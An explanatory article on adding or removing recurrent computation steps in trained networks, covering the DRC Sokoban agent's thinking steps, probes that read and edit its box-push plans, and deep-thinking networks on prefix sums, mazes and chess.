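# Adding and removing recurrent steps in Sokoban agents and deep-thinking networks

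## What does it mean to give a trained network more or fewer steps?

Most neural networks pass an input through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A recurrent network instead applies the same block of weights repeatedly, each time to its own previous output. The number of repetitions is separate from the weights, so someone with a trained network can raise or lower it, leave everything else the same, and see how the answers change.

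Researchers have given more or fewer steps to two families of small trained networks. The DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) agent learns by trial and error to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Deep-thinking networks learn from worked solutions to trace paths through mazes, add up strings of bits and pick the best move in chess puzzles. "More steps" means different things in the two families, and sometimes in two experiments on the same agent, so the results are hard to interpret without knowing which unit each experiment uses.

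### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

A Sokoban level is a grid with walls, boxes and target squares. The player moves one square at a time and wins when every box is on a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner without a target is stuck there and the level is lost. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) links the game's difficulty to these irreversible mistakes. It also cites a proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the level.

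The Sokoban experiments use computer-generated puzzles from *boxoban levels* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2018). Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is always wall, leaving an 8×8 area for play. The unfiltered set has 900,000 levels for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The medium set has 450,000 for training and 50,000 for validation, and the hard set has 3,332 levels in total.

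Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), who introduced the DRC agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, defined "medium" and "hard" levels by what their own agents failed to solve. For the medium set, they trained a small agent with one recurrent layer, which ran once per move, and wiped its memory at every time step. It solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept only those that this agent could not solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a larger agent, with three layers run three times per move, on a mixture of easy and medium levels until it solved around 85%. They then tested it on a separate collection of medium levels and kept the first 3,332 that it failed to solve in ten attempts.

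A medium level is therefore, roughly, one that a single pass through a single recurrent layer does not solve when nothing carries over from earlier moves. This selection makes medium levels a natural place to look for benefits from extra computation, but for the same reason, a gain on them may not carry over to Sokoban levels in general. Guez and colleagues' best agents solved 99% of unfiltered, 95% of medium and 80% of hard levels.

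### The DRC agent

The DRC is a model-free reinforcement learning agent. It learns from rewards, without being given an explicit model of how the game responds to its moves or a search routine that uses one. In Sokoban, it earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it places on a target. It loses 1 point for each box it removes from a target and a small amount for every game step.

At each environment step, an encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers, iₜ, with a short list of values for each square. The encoder's convolutional layers compute a square's new values from a small window of squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. D ConvLSTM layers follow the encoder. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with a memory and learned gates, which control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to write and how much to pass on.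 A ConvLSTM does this separately for every square and preserves the layout of the board.

One pass through the whole stack is a tick. DRC(D,N) denotes an agent with D layers that makes N ticks per environment step. Write sₜ₋₁ for everything the layers hold in memory at the end of the previous step. For N = 3 the update is

sₜ = tick(tick(tick(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

and for other values of N the nesting is N deep. After the last tick, the top layer's output joins the encoded board and passes through an ordinary fully connected network, which produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come.

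The network receives the same encoded board iₜ at every tick, so the puzzle stays available however long the agent runs. The state sₜ carries over to the next environment step, so computation accumulates during play. A DRC(3,3) has run 33 ticks by its eleventh move but only three by its first, when a wrong push can already make the level unsolvable.

Each layer in the stack has its own weights, which are reused at every tick, so raising D adds parameters but raising N does not. Guez and colleagues note that DRC(1,9) has exactly as many parameters as DRC(1,1).

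### Deep-thinking networks

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, wanted to know whether a network trained on small problems could solve bigger ones by running for longer, as an ordinary algorithm does. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, wrote the design as

f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x)))

Here x is the puzzle and p is a convolutional layer that turns it into a grid of features. The shared block r has four convolutional layers, and rᵐ means the network applies the block m times. The output head h, three more convolutional layers, converts the final features into a yes-or-no answer for each position. Each application of r is one iteration. Ten iterations give an effective depth of 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44 layers.

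The networks train on three tasks with known answers:

- Prefix sums: given a string of bits, output at each position the sum of all bits so far, modulo two. Training strings have 32 bits.
- Mazes: given an image with the start and end marked, mark the pixels on the shortest path. Training mazes are 9×9.
- Chess puzzles: given a mid-game position, mark the square that the best move starts from and the square where it ends. Training uses the 600,000 easiest puzzles, as rated through play on the website Lichess.

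Every layer is convolutional, so a trained network accepts a longer string or a larger maze without modification. Chessboards are all the same size, so harder chess puzzles are instead those with a higher rating. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that the rating may be a poor measure of how much computation a puzzle needs. The tasks are still in use. *DART* (2026) takes its maze and chess data from the same package, and *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) trains on 32-bit prefix sums and tests on 512-bit ones.

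In this formula, unlike in the DRC, the puzzle x enters only once, through p, and afterwards the block r works only on its own output. Bansal and colleagues later added recall, a connection that feeds x back in at every iteration, along with a new training objective called progressive loss.

### Ways of changing the step count

Experimenters can change how long a trained network computes in several ways, which are easy to confuse. None of the methods below changes the weights.

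| Intervention | What the experimenter does | What happens to the stored state |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking steps | Makes a DRC agent wait for some environment steps before its first move, with N ticks at each | It carries over into play |
| Changed ticks per step | Runs a DRC with a different N at every environment step | It carries over, after more or fewer updates |
| More iterations | Raises m in a deep-thinking network above its training value | The network keeps updating it |
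| Early readout | Takes an answer before the last tick or iteration | Unchanged, if the run then continues |
| State reset | Wipes the memory between environment steps and leaves N alone | It is lost, along with all earlier computation |

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines thinking steps as time steps in which the agent repeatedly receives the same observation and the environment does not execute the agent's chosen actions. Guez and colleagues got the same effect by replacing the agent's chosen action with one that does nothing, up to ten times at the start of an episode.

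Adding thinking steps is similar to changing N, the number of ticks per step. While the agent waits, iₜ stays the same, so the equation above nests deeper. K thinking steps followed by a move amount to (K + 1) × N ticks on the same board. Six thinking steps in DRC(3,3) therefore have the same effect as raising N from 3 to 21 for the first move and then returning it to 3. A lasting change to N is a bigger disturbance because it also alters the computation behind every later move.

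In a deep-thinking network, applying h after n iterations gives exactly f(x; n), the answer of a network that stopped there, so one long run yields the answers for every shorter one. Schwarzschild and colleagues used this to look at the output of each iteration, and they scored their networks on whichever iteration gave the most confident answer. By contrast, a DRC that acts after one tick instead of three also passes a less developed state to the next environment step, so any damage can build up over an episode. Reading information out of the state partway through a step and then letting all three ticks finish doesn't change how the agent plays.

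A state reset leaves the agent its N ticks for each move but removes the computation carried over from earlier moves. Guez and colleagues trained the agent that selected the medium levels this way, so it never had a memory of earlier moves, unlike an agent that learned to rely on such a memory and then lost it.

The difference between altering a finished network and training another one matters in every comparison of step counts. DRC(3,3), DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) all perform nine layer updates per environment step. Bush and colleagues trained one of each. Their DRC(3,3) solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels after 250 million steps of training, while DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% and DRC(1,9) 84.9% after 100 million. These scores reflect differences in design and training between three networks with different weights. They don't show how the finished DRC(3,3) would perform if it ran for nine ticks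 per step. For deep-thinking networks, Schwarzschild and colleagues report both on networks trained separately with different numbers of iterations and on single networks run for longer after training. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of extra steps.

### Counting steps, and how far a signal can travel

DRC(3,3) runs three ticks per step, and each tick updates three layers. Six thinking steps therefore add 18 ticks, or 54 layer updates, so the agent makes its first move after 63 updates instead of the usual nine.

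The unit matters when agents have different numbers of layers and ticks per step. Bush and colleagues gave each of their three agents five thinking steps. This added 15 ticks for DRC(3,3), 45 for DRC(1,9) and 5 for DRC(9,1), but 45 layer updates for all three.

The number of layer updates also limits how far information can move across the board. The DRC's recurrent layers use 3×3 filters, which compute a square's new values from that square and its eight neighbours. Local information therefore travels at most one square per layer update, in any direction including diagonally. The top layer's output feeds the bottom layer at the next tick, so the nine updates in one environment step of DRC(3,3) happen in sequence and can move local information up to nine squares. The encoder extends this range slightly at the start. In the agent of Taufeeque and colleagues, it has two layers with 4×4 filters,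 so the encoded values for each square depend on a 7×7 area of the board.

Nine squares are enough to cross an 8×8 playing area in a straight line, but the median solution in the unfiltered training set takes 30 moves, according to Taufeeque and colleagues. A procedure that extended a route from one end by one square per layer would add nine squares per environment step, so it would need at least four steps to cover that length. A network could finish sooner by extending several pieces of a route at once. Still, this estimate helps explain why a DRC might not have finished its solution when it has to make its first move.

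Two parts of the architecture are not subject to the nine-square limit. The fully connected layers at the end take the entire board as input, so the final choice of a move can depend on distant squares. The other part, pool-and-inject, works inside the recurrence. At each tick it takes the maximum and average of every channel over the whole board (the DRC has 32 channels per layer, one for each number it stores at a square), transforms them and supplies the results to the layers at the next tick. Information that some square has a high value can therefore reach the far corner in one tick, but pooling discards which square it was unless the value itself encodes a position. Guez and colleagues found that removing pool-and-inject slowed early learning but left final performance the same, so the agent evidently does not depend on it.

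By the same calculation, a signal in a deep-thinking network can travel four pixels per iteration in a maze, because each iteration has four layers with filters three units wide. That is about two maze cells, since the 201×201 mazes in Bansal and colleagues' paper have 166,464 pixels, or 408 on a side, which makes each cell about two pixels wide. Recall adds a fifth layer to the block, which is why they equate 2,000 iterations with 10,004 layers. If that layer's filter is also three units wide, the signal can travel five pixels per iteration.

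The limit is strict for prefix sums because the last bit of the answer depends on every bit of the input. In a 512-bit string, information has to travel 511 places. The layers in p and h carry it four places, and the shared block has to carry it the other 507. That takes at least 127 iterations at four places per iteration, or 102 at five. Both training programmes used far fewer, with Bansal and colleagues using 30 at most. A network that stops at 30 iterations cannot compute the last bit of such a string, whatever it has learned. When accuracy on long strings rises with more iterations, some of the rise comes from information reaching output bits it could not reach before.

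However, having enough reach to cover the whole string does not by itself solve the problem. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared their recurrent networks with 68-layer feed-forward networks, which have separate weights in every block and the same reach as a recurrent network at 16 iterations. On strings longer than those in training, the recurrent networks with added iterations did much better than the feed-forward ones. The repeated block had evidently learned something that carried over to longer inputs.

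### Why Guez and colleagues varied the step count

A question about planning motivated the Sokoban work. Many definitions require a planner to look ahead using an explicit model of its environment, which would exclude the DRC from the start. Guez and colleagues thought this too narrow because it would rule out even a deep network that had learned from examples to imitate such a planner almost perfectly. They judged planning by behaviour instead, and named three characteristics that an agent able to plan should show.

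An agent that plans should generalise across a huge range of situations, because it can work out what to do in unfamiliar positions where a memorised response would fail. Computer-generated levels test this, as do levels with more boxes than the agent saw in training. When levels had seven boxes instead of four, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%.

Guez and colleagues reasoned that an agent that plans should learn from little data, because the rules of a game are easier to learn than the value of every position. They cut the training set from 900,000 levels to 10,000 and to 1,000. With 10,000 levels, the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1).

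An agent that plans should also make good use of additional thinking time, especially where a wrong decision is irreversible. Of the three marks of planning, only this one is tested by changing the amount of computation while the weights and the puzzle stay fixed. Whether it is enough to establish planning is disputed. Guez and colleagues tested it in Sokoban by holding the agent still at the start of each episode, before it could push a box.

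## Does a Sokoban agent solve more levels when it is made to wait before moving?

A DRC agent made to wait a few steps before its first move solves about five percentage points more of the medium levels. Guez and colleagues reported this in 2019, and two later papers found the same effect in newly trained agents. This is a net gain, since waiting also makes the agent fail some levels it would otherwise have solved. After the first few steps, more waiting usually adds nothing.

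### How large the gain is

Guez and colleagues tested five networks, all trained on unfiltered levels, on the same 5,000 medium levels. The solve rate of the DRC networks rose by about 5% when they were given up to ten thinking steps at the start of each episode.

They ran the same test on a plain LSTM, whose memory is a single list of numbers with no board layout, and found no improvement. Any recurrent agent begins an episode with an empty memory, so waiting might help simply by filling it. The LSTM result is some evidence against this explanation, because the LSTM begins with an empty memory too. The comparison isn't clean, however, because LSTMs play Sokoban much worse than the DRC. Even a larger LSTM, with three layers and three ticks per step, solved only 74% of unfiltered levels after a billion steps of training, while DRC(3,3) solved 99%. An agent that weak may not benefit from extra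 time, whatever the reason the DRC does.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the experiment on ten times as many levels. Their agent was the DRC(3,3) that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues describe, trained for two billion steps on unfiltered levels. It solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test set, which left almost no room for improvement, so they measured the effect of waiting on all 50,000 medium validation levels. They fed the network the first observation up to 16 extra times before letting it play. The solve rate rose from 76.6% with no wait to 81.3% with six thinking steps, and none of the longer waits did better.

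Six thinking steps increased the agent's solve rate on medium levels by about three quarters as much as the second billion steps of training, which had raised it from 70.4% to 76.6%. A feed-forward network with more than twice as many parameters solved 59.4% of the medium levels. It can't benefit from thinking steps, because it has no memory and computes the same output whenever it receives the same board.

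The 4.7-point gain was originally measured at six thinking steps, and a separate level-by-level comparison at six steps gives the same result to within rounding. A later paper on this agent, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), incorrectly attributes the gain to feeding the network its first observation ten times. The error may come from Guez and colleagues' experiments, where the longest wait was ten steps.

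Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3), for 250 million steps instead of two billion, and showed it the board as a grid of symbols instead of a picture. When they made it wait five steps before moving, it also solved more of the 1,000 medium levels they tested it on. Garriga-Alonso is also an author of this paper, so the two teams overlap.

With five thinking steps, the DRC(9,1) agent solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels and the DRC(1,9) agent an additional 0.8%. Both agents received the same number of extra layer updates, so the gain does not depend only on the amount of extra computation.

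The 0.8% could easily be chance. If Bush and colleagues used 1,000 levels here too, it is a net difference of eight levels. For an agent that gained and lost levels as often as the one Garriga-Alonso and colleagues studied, the net result would vary by nine or ten levels through chance alone. With only one trained network of each kind, we also can't tell whether the difference comes from the design or from that particular training run.

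### Levels won and levels lost

A rise of 4.7 points could mean that the agent still solves every level it solved before, plus some new ones, or that it solves many new levels but fails nearly as many that it used to solve. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared its play on each medium level with no wait and with six thinking steps. The return in the table is the total reward the agent collects in an episode.

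| Outcome with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of medium levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| Newly failed | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, higher return | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, lower return | 5.26% |
| Failed both times, same or higher return | 15.14% |
| Failed both times, lower return | 1.36% |

The solve rates can be calculated from the rows. Without a wait, the agent solved 76.6% of levels, which is the sum of the newly failed levels and the three groups it solved both times. With the wait, it lost the newly failed levels (2.23%) and gained the newly solved ones (6.87%), for a total of 81.3%.

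On 50,000 levels, that is about 3,400 newly solved and 1,100 newly failed. Waiting let the agent solve 29% of the levels it had been failing and made it fail 3% of those it had been solving. Some results might change between any two runs if the agent picks its moves at random from the probabilities it computes. But those changes should go in both directions about equally often, and here the gains outnumber the losses by three to one.

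For most levels, waiting did not change whether the agent solved them. Among the levels it solved both with and without the wait, waiting left the return unchanged in 67%, raised it in 26% and lowered it in 7%. A higher return on a solved level means a shorter solution, because every solution earns 10 points for finishing and a net 4 for the boxes, so only the total penalty, at 0.1 per step, can differ.

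Part of this improvement comes from how steps are counted. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe a level that the agent solved both with and without waiting. Without a wait, it walked down, up and down again, then repeated part of the trip before touching a box. After six thinking steps, it went straight to the first box and played exactly the same solution. On this level, thinking first removed the agent's pacing, its habit of walking in a cycle without touching a box, but didn't improve how it pushed the boxes. Because the experimenters repeated the observation without advancing the game, the thinking steps apparently used no game time.

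Waiting can also lengthen a solution. On another level, the agent without a wait pushed one box part of the way, put two others on their targets, and then finished the first box on its way back to the fourth. With the wait, it set off in the other direction and started with a box it had previously left until third. It still solved the level but wasted moves walking back across the board.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues picked these cases from the first ten levels in each category because they were illustrative, so the cases show what can happen but not how often. The paper gives no such example for the 2.23% of levels that are newly failed, so these remain the least understood part of the result.

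### Which levels benefit

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured how hard the levels were by solving them with A*, a standard search algorithm. At each stage, A* chooses from the positions it has reached the one with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. It then expands that node, which means generating every position one move away. They estimated the moves remaining by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target, counting squares horizontally and vertically and ignoring walls. Each level took between a few seconds and 15 minutes on a single processor.

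This gave them two measures of difficulty: the length of the shortest solution and the number of nodes that A* expanded to find it. They then sorted the levels by the shortest wait the agent needed to solve them. Levels that needed a longer wait had longer optimal solutions on average. The number of nodes rose only weakly with the wait, and the results were noisy for short waits.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspect that the network and A* use different heuristics. The length of the shortest solution depends only on the level, but the number of nodes A* expands also depends on how accurate its distance estimate is. If a wall separates a box from a nearby target, the estimate is too low, and A* may expand many nearby positions before it tries the longer route around the wall. A network that has learned how walls block boxes might not make this mistake. The weak correlation therefore shows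 that the time the network needs is a poor match for the number of nodes this particular search expands, but it doesn't rule out that the network is searching.

The link with solution length fits the limit on how far information can travel. Extending a route of median length from one end takes at least four environment steps, which is roughly consistent with a benefit that peaks after six. But the experiment wasn't designed to test this, and solution length is only a rough proxy for the distance information has to cover.

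Sorting levels by the first wait at which the agent solves them would put the longest solutions in the groups with the longest waits even if each extra step only changed the agent's choices at random. Each wait would then be another attempt at the level, and the agent would solve most of the easy levels on the first attempt and leave the hard ones for later attempts.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that a smaller agent, DRC(1,1), also solves more medium levels after waiting, but the levels it gained did not have longer solutions as the wait increased. They conclude that the smaller network has a limited capacity for long plans, which extra time does not increase. The result is also a partial check on whether the sorting alone produced the trend, because if it had, we would expect to see the trend in both agents.

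### Early pushes that block the level

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also suggest that, without a wait, the agent sometimes finds a quick way to place some of the boxes, acts on it immediately and makes the level unsolvable. They tested this by recording when the first, second, third and fourth box reached a target.

Across all levels, thinking steps made every box arrive sooner. On the levels that the agent solved after six thinking steps but not without them, the first three boxes arrived later and the fourth arrived sooner. One would expect this delay if the agent had given up a tempting early push.

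The result for the fourth box is less informative. A level ends when all four boxes are on targets, so on a failed level a fourth box can count as placed only if the agent had taken another one off its target. The averages leave out boxes that never reached a target, so the figure for play without a wait must come from a small and unusual set of episodes.

One level shows how waiting can help. Without a wait, the agent first pushed one box one square to the right, then went back for a second. By then, a third box could no longer reach its target. The agent placed the boxes it still could and then mostly stood still. When given six thinking steps before moving, it started with the second box and solved the level.

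Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that training produces an agent that moves too soon because every step is penalized. An agent may earn more reward on average by playing most levels quickly, even if it occasionally blunders.

A rough calculation suggests that, on the levels it trained on, an agent that always waited six steps would lose reward if those steps were penalized, unless waiting also made its solutions several moves shorter. The six steps would subtract 0.6 points on every level. The agent already solves 99.3% of unfiltered levels, so waiting could at most let it solve the other 0.7%. A solved level earns at most 14 points, and a failed one loses at most 12 in step penalties over 120 steps, so each additional solved level would add less than 26 points. Averaged over all levels, the gain would be less than 0.2 points.

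The penalty may not be the whole explanation. Guez and colleagues list a step penalty of 0.01, a tenth as large, and their agents gained about as much from waiting. Both groups' agents might move before they are ready because their design doesn't let them postpone a move without a penalty. The version of the game that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used has four actions, one for each direction, and none for standing still.

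### Larger boards and a replacement controller

So far, every level has been a 10×10 board with four boxes. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also tried their agent on 23 collections of levels from a Sokoban website, many of them with bigger boards. They first had to replace the part of the network that chooses the moves.

The recurrent layers apply the same filters at every square, so they can process a board of any size. The fully connected network on top of them can't process squares outside the original grid, because it has a separate set of weights for each of that grid's 100 squares, about 0.8 million parameters in all.

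They replaced it with a linear probe with 135 parameters and left the recurrent layers unchanged. For each of the four moves, the probe computes a score at every square from the 32 numbers that the top recurrent layer stores there. It then summarises the grid of scores by their average, their maximum and the proportion that are positive, and combines these into one score for the move. The three summaries can be computed for a board of any size.

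The replacement probe predicts the next move with only 77.9% accuracy, according to Taufeeque and colleagues (2025). Some of its errors may be harmless, such as taking a different route to the same box, but a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A failure on a large board could therefore come from the probe, so the solve rates below may understate what the recurrent layers can do.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested waits of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 steps. The table shows some of the collections.

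| Collection | Levels | Solved with no wait | Best solve rate | Thinking steps at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitri & Yorick | 61 | 86.9% | 93.4% | 2 |
| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 60 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Simple sokoban | 61 | 55.7% | 62.3% | 16 |
| Sokoban Jr. 2 | 54 | 48.1% | 53.7% | 2 |
| Microban | 155 | 31.0% | 31.6% | 64 |
| Yoshio Automatic | 52 | 28.8% | 36.5% | 2 |
| XSokoban | 40 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 128 |
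| Sokoban | 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |

The agent does best on levels that people find easy, such as those in Dimitri & Yorick, a children's set with small boards and at most five boxes. The researchers themselves failed or struggled on the collections where the agent solved nothing. Still, the agent solved some boards far larger than any it trained on, the largest being a 14-by-27 board in Sokoban Jr. 2.

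Garriga-Alonso and colleagues say that waiting two to four steps helps somewhat and that waiting longer brings no benefit, except on XSokoban. Their own figures show four more exceptions. Of the 23 collections, 11 improved with some amount of waiting. Six of those peaked at two or four steps, three at 16, Microban at 64 and XSokoban at 128.

These peaks are weak evidence because the gains are only one level out of 155 on Microban and one out of 40 on XSokoban. Picking the best of eight settings after seeing the results also makes a gain look larger than it is. The 50,000 medium levels are much better evidence for the size of the effect.

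### When extra time is not what the agent lacks

The agent fails some levels for a reason other than lack of time. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues built levels in which the agent has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through vertical lanes that zig-zag across the board. Adding and lengthening lanes can extend the pattern to any size. The agent solved these levels up to 15×15, with five lanes, and failed on every larger one, where it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route.

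The 2025 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues explains why. They identified numbers in the network's memory that represent future box pushes, and tracked them on a 40×40 level that the agent also fails. The numbers got weaker with distance, and the route stopped after 10 to 15 squares, even 50 steps into the episode. By then the network had run 150 ticks, or 450 layer updates. That is enough for local information to cross the board many times, so the signal had time to arrive but faded with distance.

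They confirmed this by changing the weights, which the experiments with thinking steps never do. When they multiplied the weights that carry the memory from one update to the next by 1.2, the agent solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25, as well as the 40×40 level. The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40×40 level, but 1.2 is more likely to be correct, because the appendix gives 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the network gets stuck in a loop while its activity turns chaotic. On much larger boards, the signal faded again even with the stronger weights.

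Training on 10×10 boards does not require the network to learn a signal that persists over longer distances. On levels that need such a signal, extra thinking steps do not help because the computation has already stalled.

Extra computation also fails to solve some small problems. On one medium training level, the agent put a box on a target, removed it, put a second box on the same target, and kept repeating this cycle. A whole episode of computation was not enough for it to work out that the two boxes needed different targets. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report that such cases are rare.

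### Long waits

A long wait doesn't change the outcome on most levels, but on a few it makes the agent succeed or fail. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues show one level from the website collections that the agent solved with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more, and another that it solved only with 32 or more. The additional XSokoban level needed 128 steps, and on two further levels the agent failed however long it waited.

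Long waits may do harm because they take the network outside its training experience. None of these papers tests this conjecture, but the details of training make it plausible. Training episodes ended after 91 to 120 steps, so a wait of 128 steps is longer than any episode the agent had played. Dozens of identical observations in a row would also be unusual in normal play, because the board changes whenever the agent moves. Each training update used runs of only 20 consecutive steps, so training put little direct pressure on the network to keep its memory useful through 32 or 128 steps on an unchanging board.

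Other facts suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The agent solves some levels only after 32 or 128 steps, so its memory can remain usable through a very long wait. The level that it loses at 32 steps comes from outside the training set, so the long wait was not the only unfamiliar thing about it. And the agent already loses 2.23% of the medium levels after six thinking steps, which is hardly an extreme wait.

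Those losses may have a simpler cause than a breakdown of the memory. Additional updates can change which box the agent goes for first, as they did on the level where its solution got longer. If the new choice is usually better but sometimes worse, waiting will let the agent solve many more levels and make it fail a few that it would otherwise have solved.

Training a DRC with waits of random length would help to separate the two explanations. If long waits do harm because they are unfamiliar, the retrained agent should stop losing levels after them. If the harm comes from an unlucky change of plan, the losses should persist. Researchers have studied the comparable loss in maze-solving networks, called overthinking, much more directly. In Sokoban, the evidence that long waits do harm still comes mainly from individual levels.

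## What changes inside the Sokoban agent during the extra steps?

A DRC agent that waits at the start of an episode sees the same board at every step, so any gain must come from changes in its memory. Researchers have found that this memory stores routes for the boxes. During the extra steps, these routes get longer and match more closely what the agent later does. In ordinary play, the agent gets extra time by walking in a circle before it touches a box.

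### Reading a plan from the network's memory

Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. (2024) used almost the same method to read these routes. They labeled each square on the board with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it (up, down, left or right), or with "never". They could assign these labels only after the episode ended, because the labels depend on what the agent went on to do. They then trained a probe to predict each label from the network's activations at an earlier moment. When the predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets.

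Bush and colleagues used a very small probe. It takes the 32 numbers that one layer stores at a square and has one weight for each number and each possible answer, 160 in all. A probe this small can't work out a Sokoban solution, so if it predicts well, the network must already have done most of the computation. The same kind of probe did far worse when they trained it on the board instead of the activations. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the probe's input barely helped, which suggests that the network stores its information about a square at that square.

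The probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained takes 192 numbers per square as input, drawn from all three layers. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of predicted arrows that are right with the share of actual arrows that the probe finds. Accuracy would be misleading because the agent never pushes a box off most squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. On hard levels, excluding the first five steps of each episode, the probe reached an F1 of 86.4%. It predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

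The arrows are an incomplete plan because they leave out the order in which the agent will move the boxes and the path it will walk from one box to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues trained separate probes for the agent's own direction of movement, the next box and the next target, but these were less accurate.

### Editing the plan

A probe can pick up information that the network holds but doesn't use. To check for this, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe would read a different direction, and watched whether the agent then acted accordingly. Write h for the activations at a square and p for the probe's weights for the new direction. The probe's score for that direction is p · h, the sum of each activation times its weight. The edit is

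h′ = h + max(0, α − p · h) p / ‖p‖²

This is the smallest change that raises the score to a chosen value α, and it does nothing if the score is already that high. For the direction probes, they also set the scores of the other answers to zero. They had to search for a good α because low values often had no effect and high values made the agent act at random.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
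|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push from a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction the agent moves from a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Edits to a box's direction worked about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the edits seemed to fail when the new push would obviously trap a box, for example against a wall it would later have to leave. So they also computed a best case by trying all three alternative directions and counting a success if any of them worked without trapping the box.

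Three independent attempts that each worked 49.3% of the time would produce at least one success in 87% of cases, so the best-case figure of 82.5% is no higher than we would expect if traps had nothing to do with the failures. The average is a safer measure, and it is still about seven times the average for the agent's own direction.

Bush and colleagues tested whether edits could redirect a whole episode. They built two sets of 200 levels, each by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. The agent can choose between a short and a long route when walking to the boxes in one set, and when pushing a box to its target in the other. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction where the long route begins. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of the walking levels, depending on which layer they edited, and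 in 56% to 81% of the pushing levels. Random edits of similar size succeeded in about 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the pushing levels.

Edits to the agent's walking direction worked much better in the test by Bush and colleagues than in the earlier one by Taufeeque and colleagues. One likely reason is that the agent's stored path affects its next move only when it isn't pushing a box, as Taufeeque and colleagues found in their 2025 paper. Unlike the earlier test, the walking levels isolate that situation. Bush and colleagues also blocked the whole short route and renewed that edit at every step.

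Renewing the edit matters because the network keeps revising its plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to follow a poor plan and then stopped editing, it usually formed and followed a better one.

### How the plan develops during a wait

Researchers can use a probe to follow the agent's plan while the agent stands still. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the plan's length by adding up the lengths of the unbroken chains of arrows that start at boxes. Both the plan's length and the probe's F1 score rose over the first few thinking steps, and from one tick to the next within a step. Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps in 1,000 episodes and read the plan after each of the 15 extra ticks. F1 improved in all three layers, for both box pushes and the agent's movements.

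F1 measures how well the probe predicts what the agent goes on to do, so it would also rise if the agent were settling on a bad plan. However, the agent solves more levels after waiting, which suggests that its plans do improve on balance.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a probe on their feed-forward network, which has no memory. The probe's F1 was 84.5%, so this network also represents future box moves, but its plan did not improve over successive environment steps. The improvement in the DRC therefore seems to depend on the state it carries forward.

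Bush and colleagues also built levels where a hasty first push makes the level unsolvable. Each level has a corridor with a single entrance. One target is on the entrance square, and a second box and target are at the far end. The agent starts beside a box it can immediately push onto the entrance target. This earns a point but seals the corridor, so the agent can never reach the other box. It has to push the first box out of the way instead.

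They made copies of these levels with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. The agent needed zero, one, two and three thinking steps, respectively, to solve at least half the levels of each length. This is stronger evidence than the link between waiting and solution length in the Boxoban levels, because these levels differ only in corridor length.

In some of the longest corridors, the agent's decoded plan at the third tick, when it would normally have to move, was to step straight into the box and seal the entrance. During the wait, a walking route grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the route reached the entrance, the planned first move changed, and the agent went on to solve the level.

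Each additional thinking step let the agent handle about four more squares of corridor, less than half the nine squares that local information can travel in one environment step. This estimate is rough because the corridor lengths were four squares apart and the agent can only wait a whole number of steps. Still, it suggests that building a route takes more layer updates than carrying a signal over the same distance.

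### Pacing as a source of extra steps

Each step that a DRC(3,3) agent spends pacing gives the network three more ticks of computation without moving any boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these pacing cycles on medium levels, after merging overlapping ones. Most began in the first five steps of an episode.

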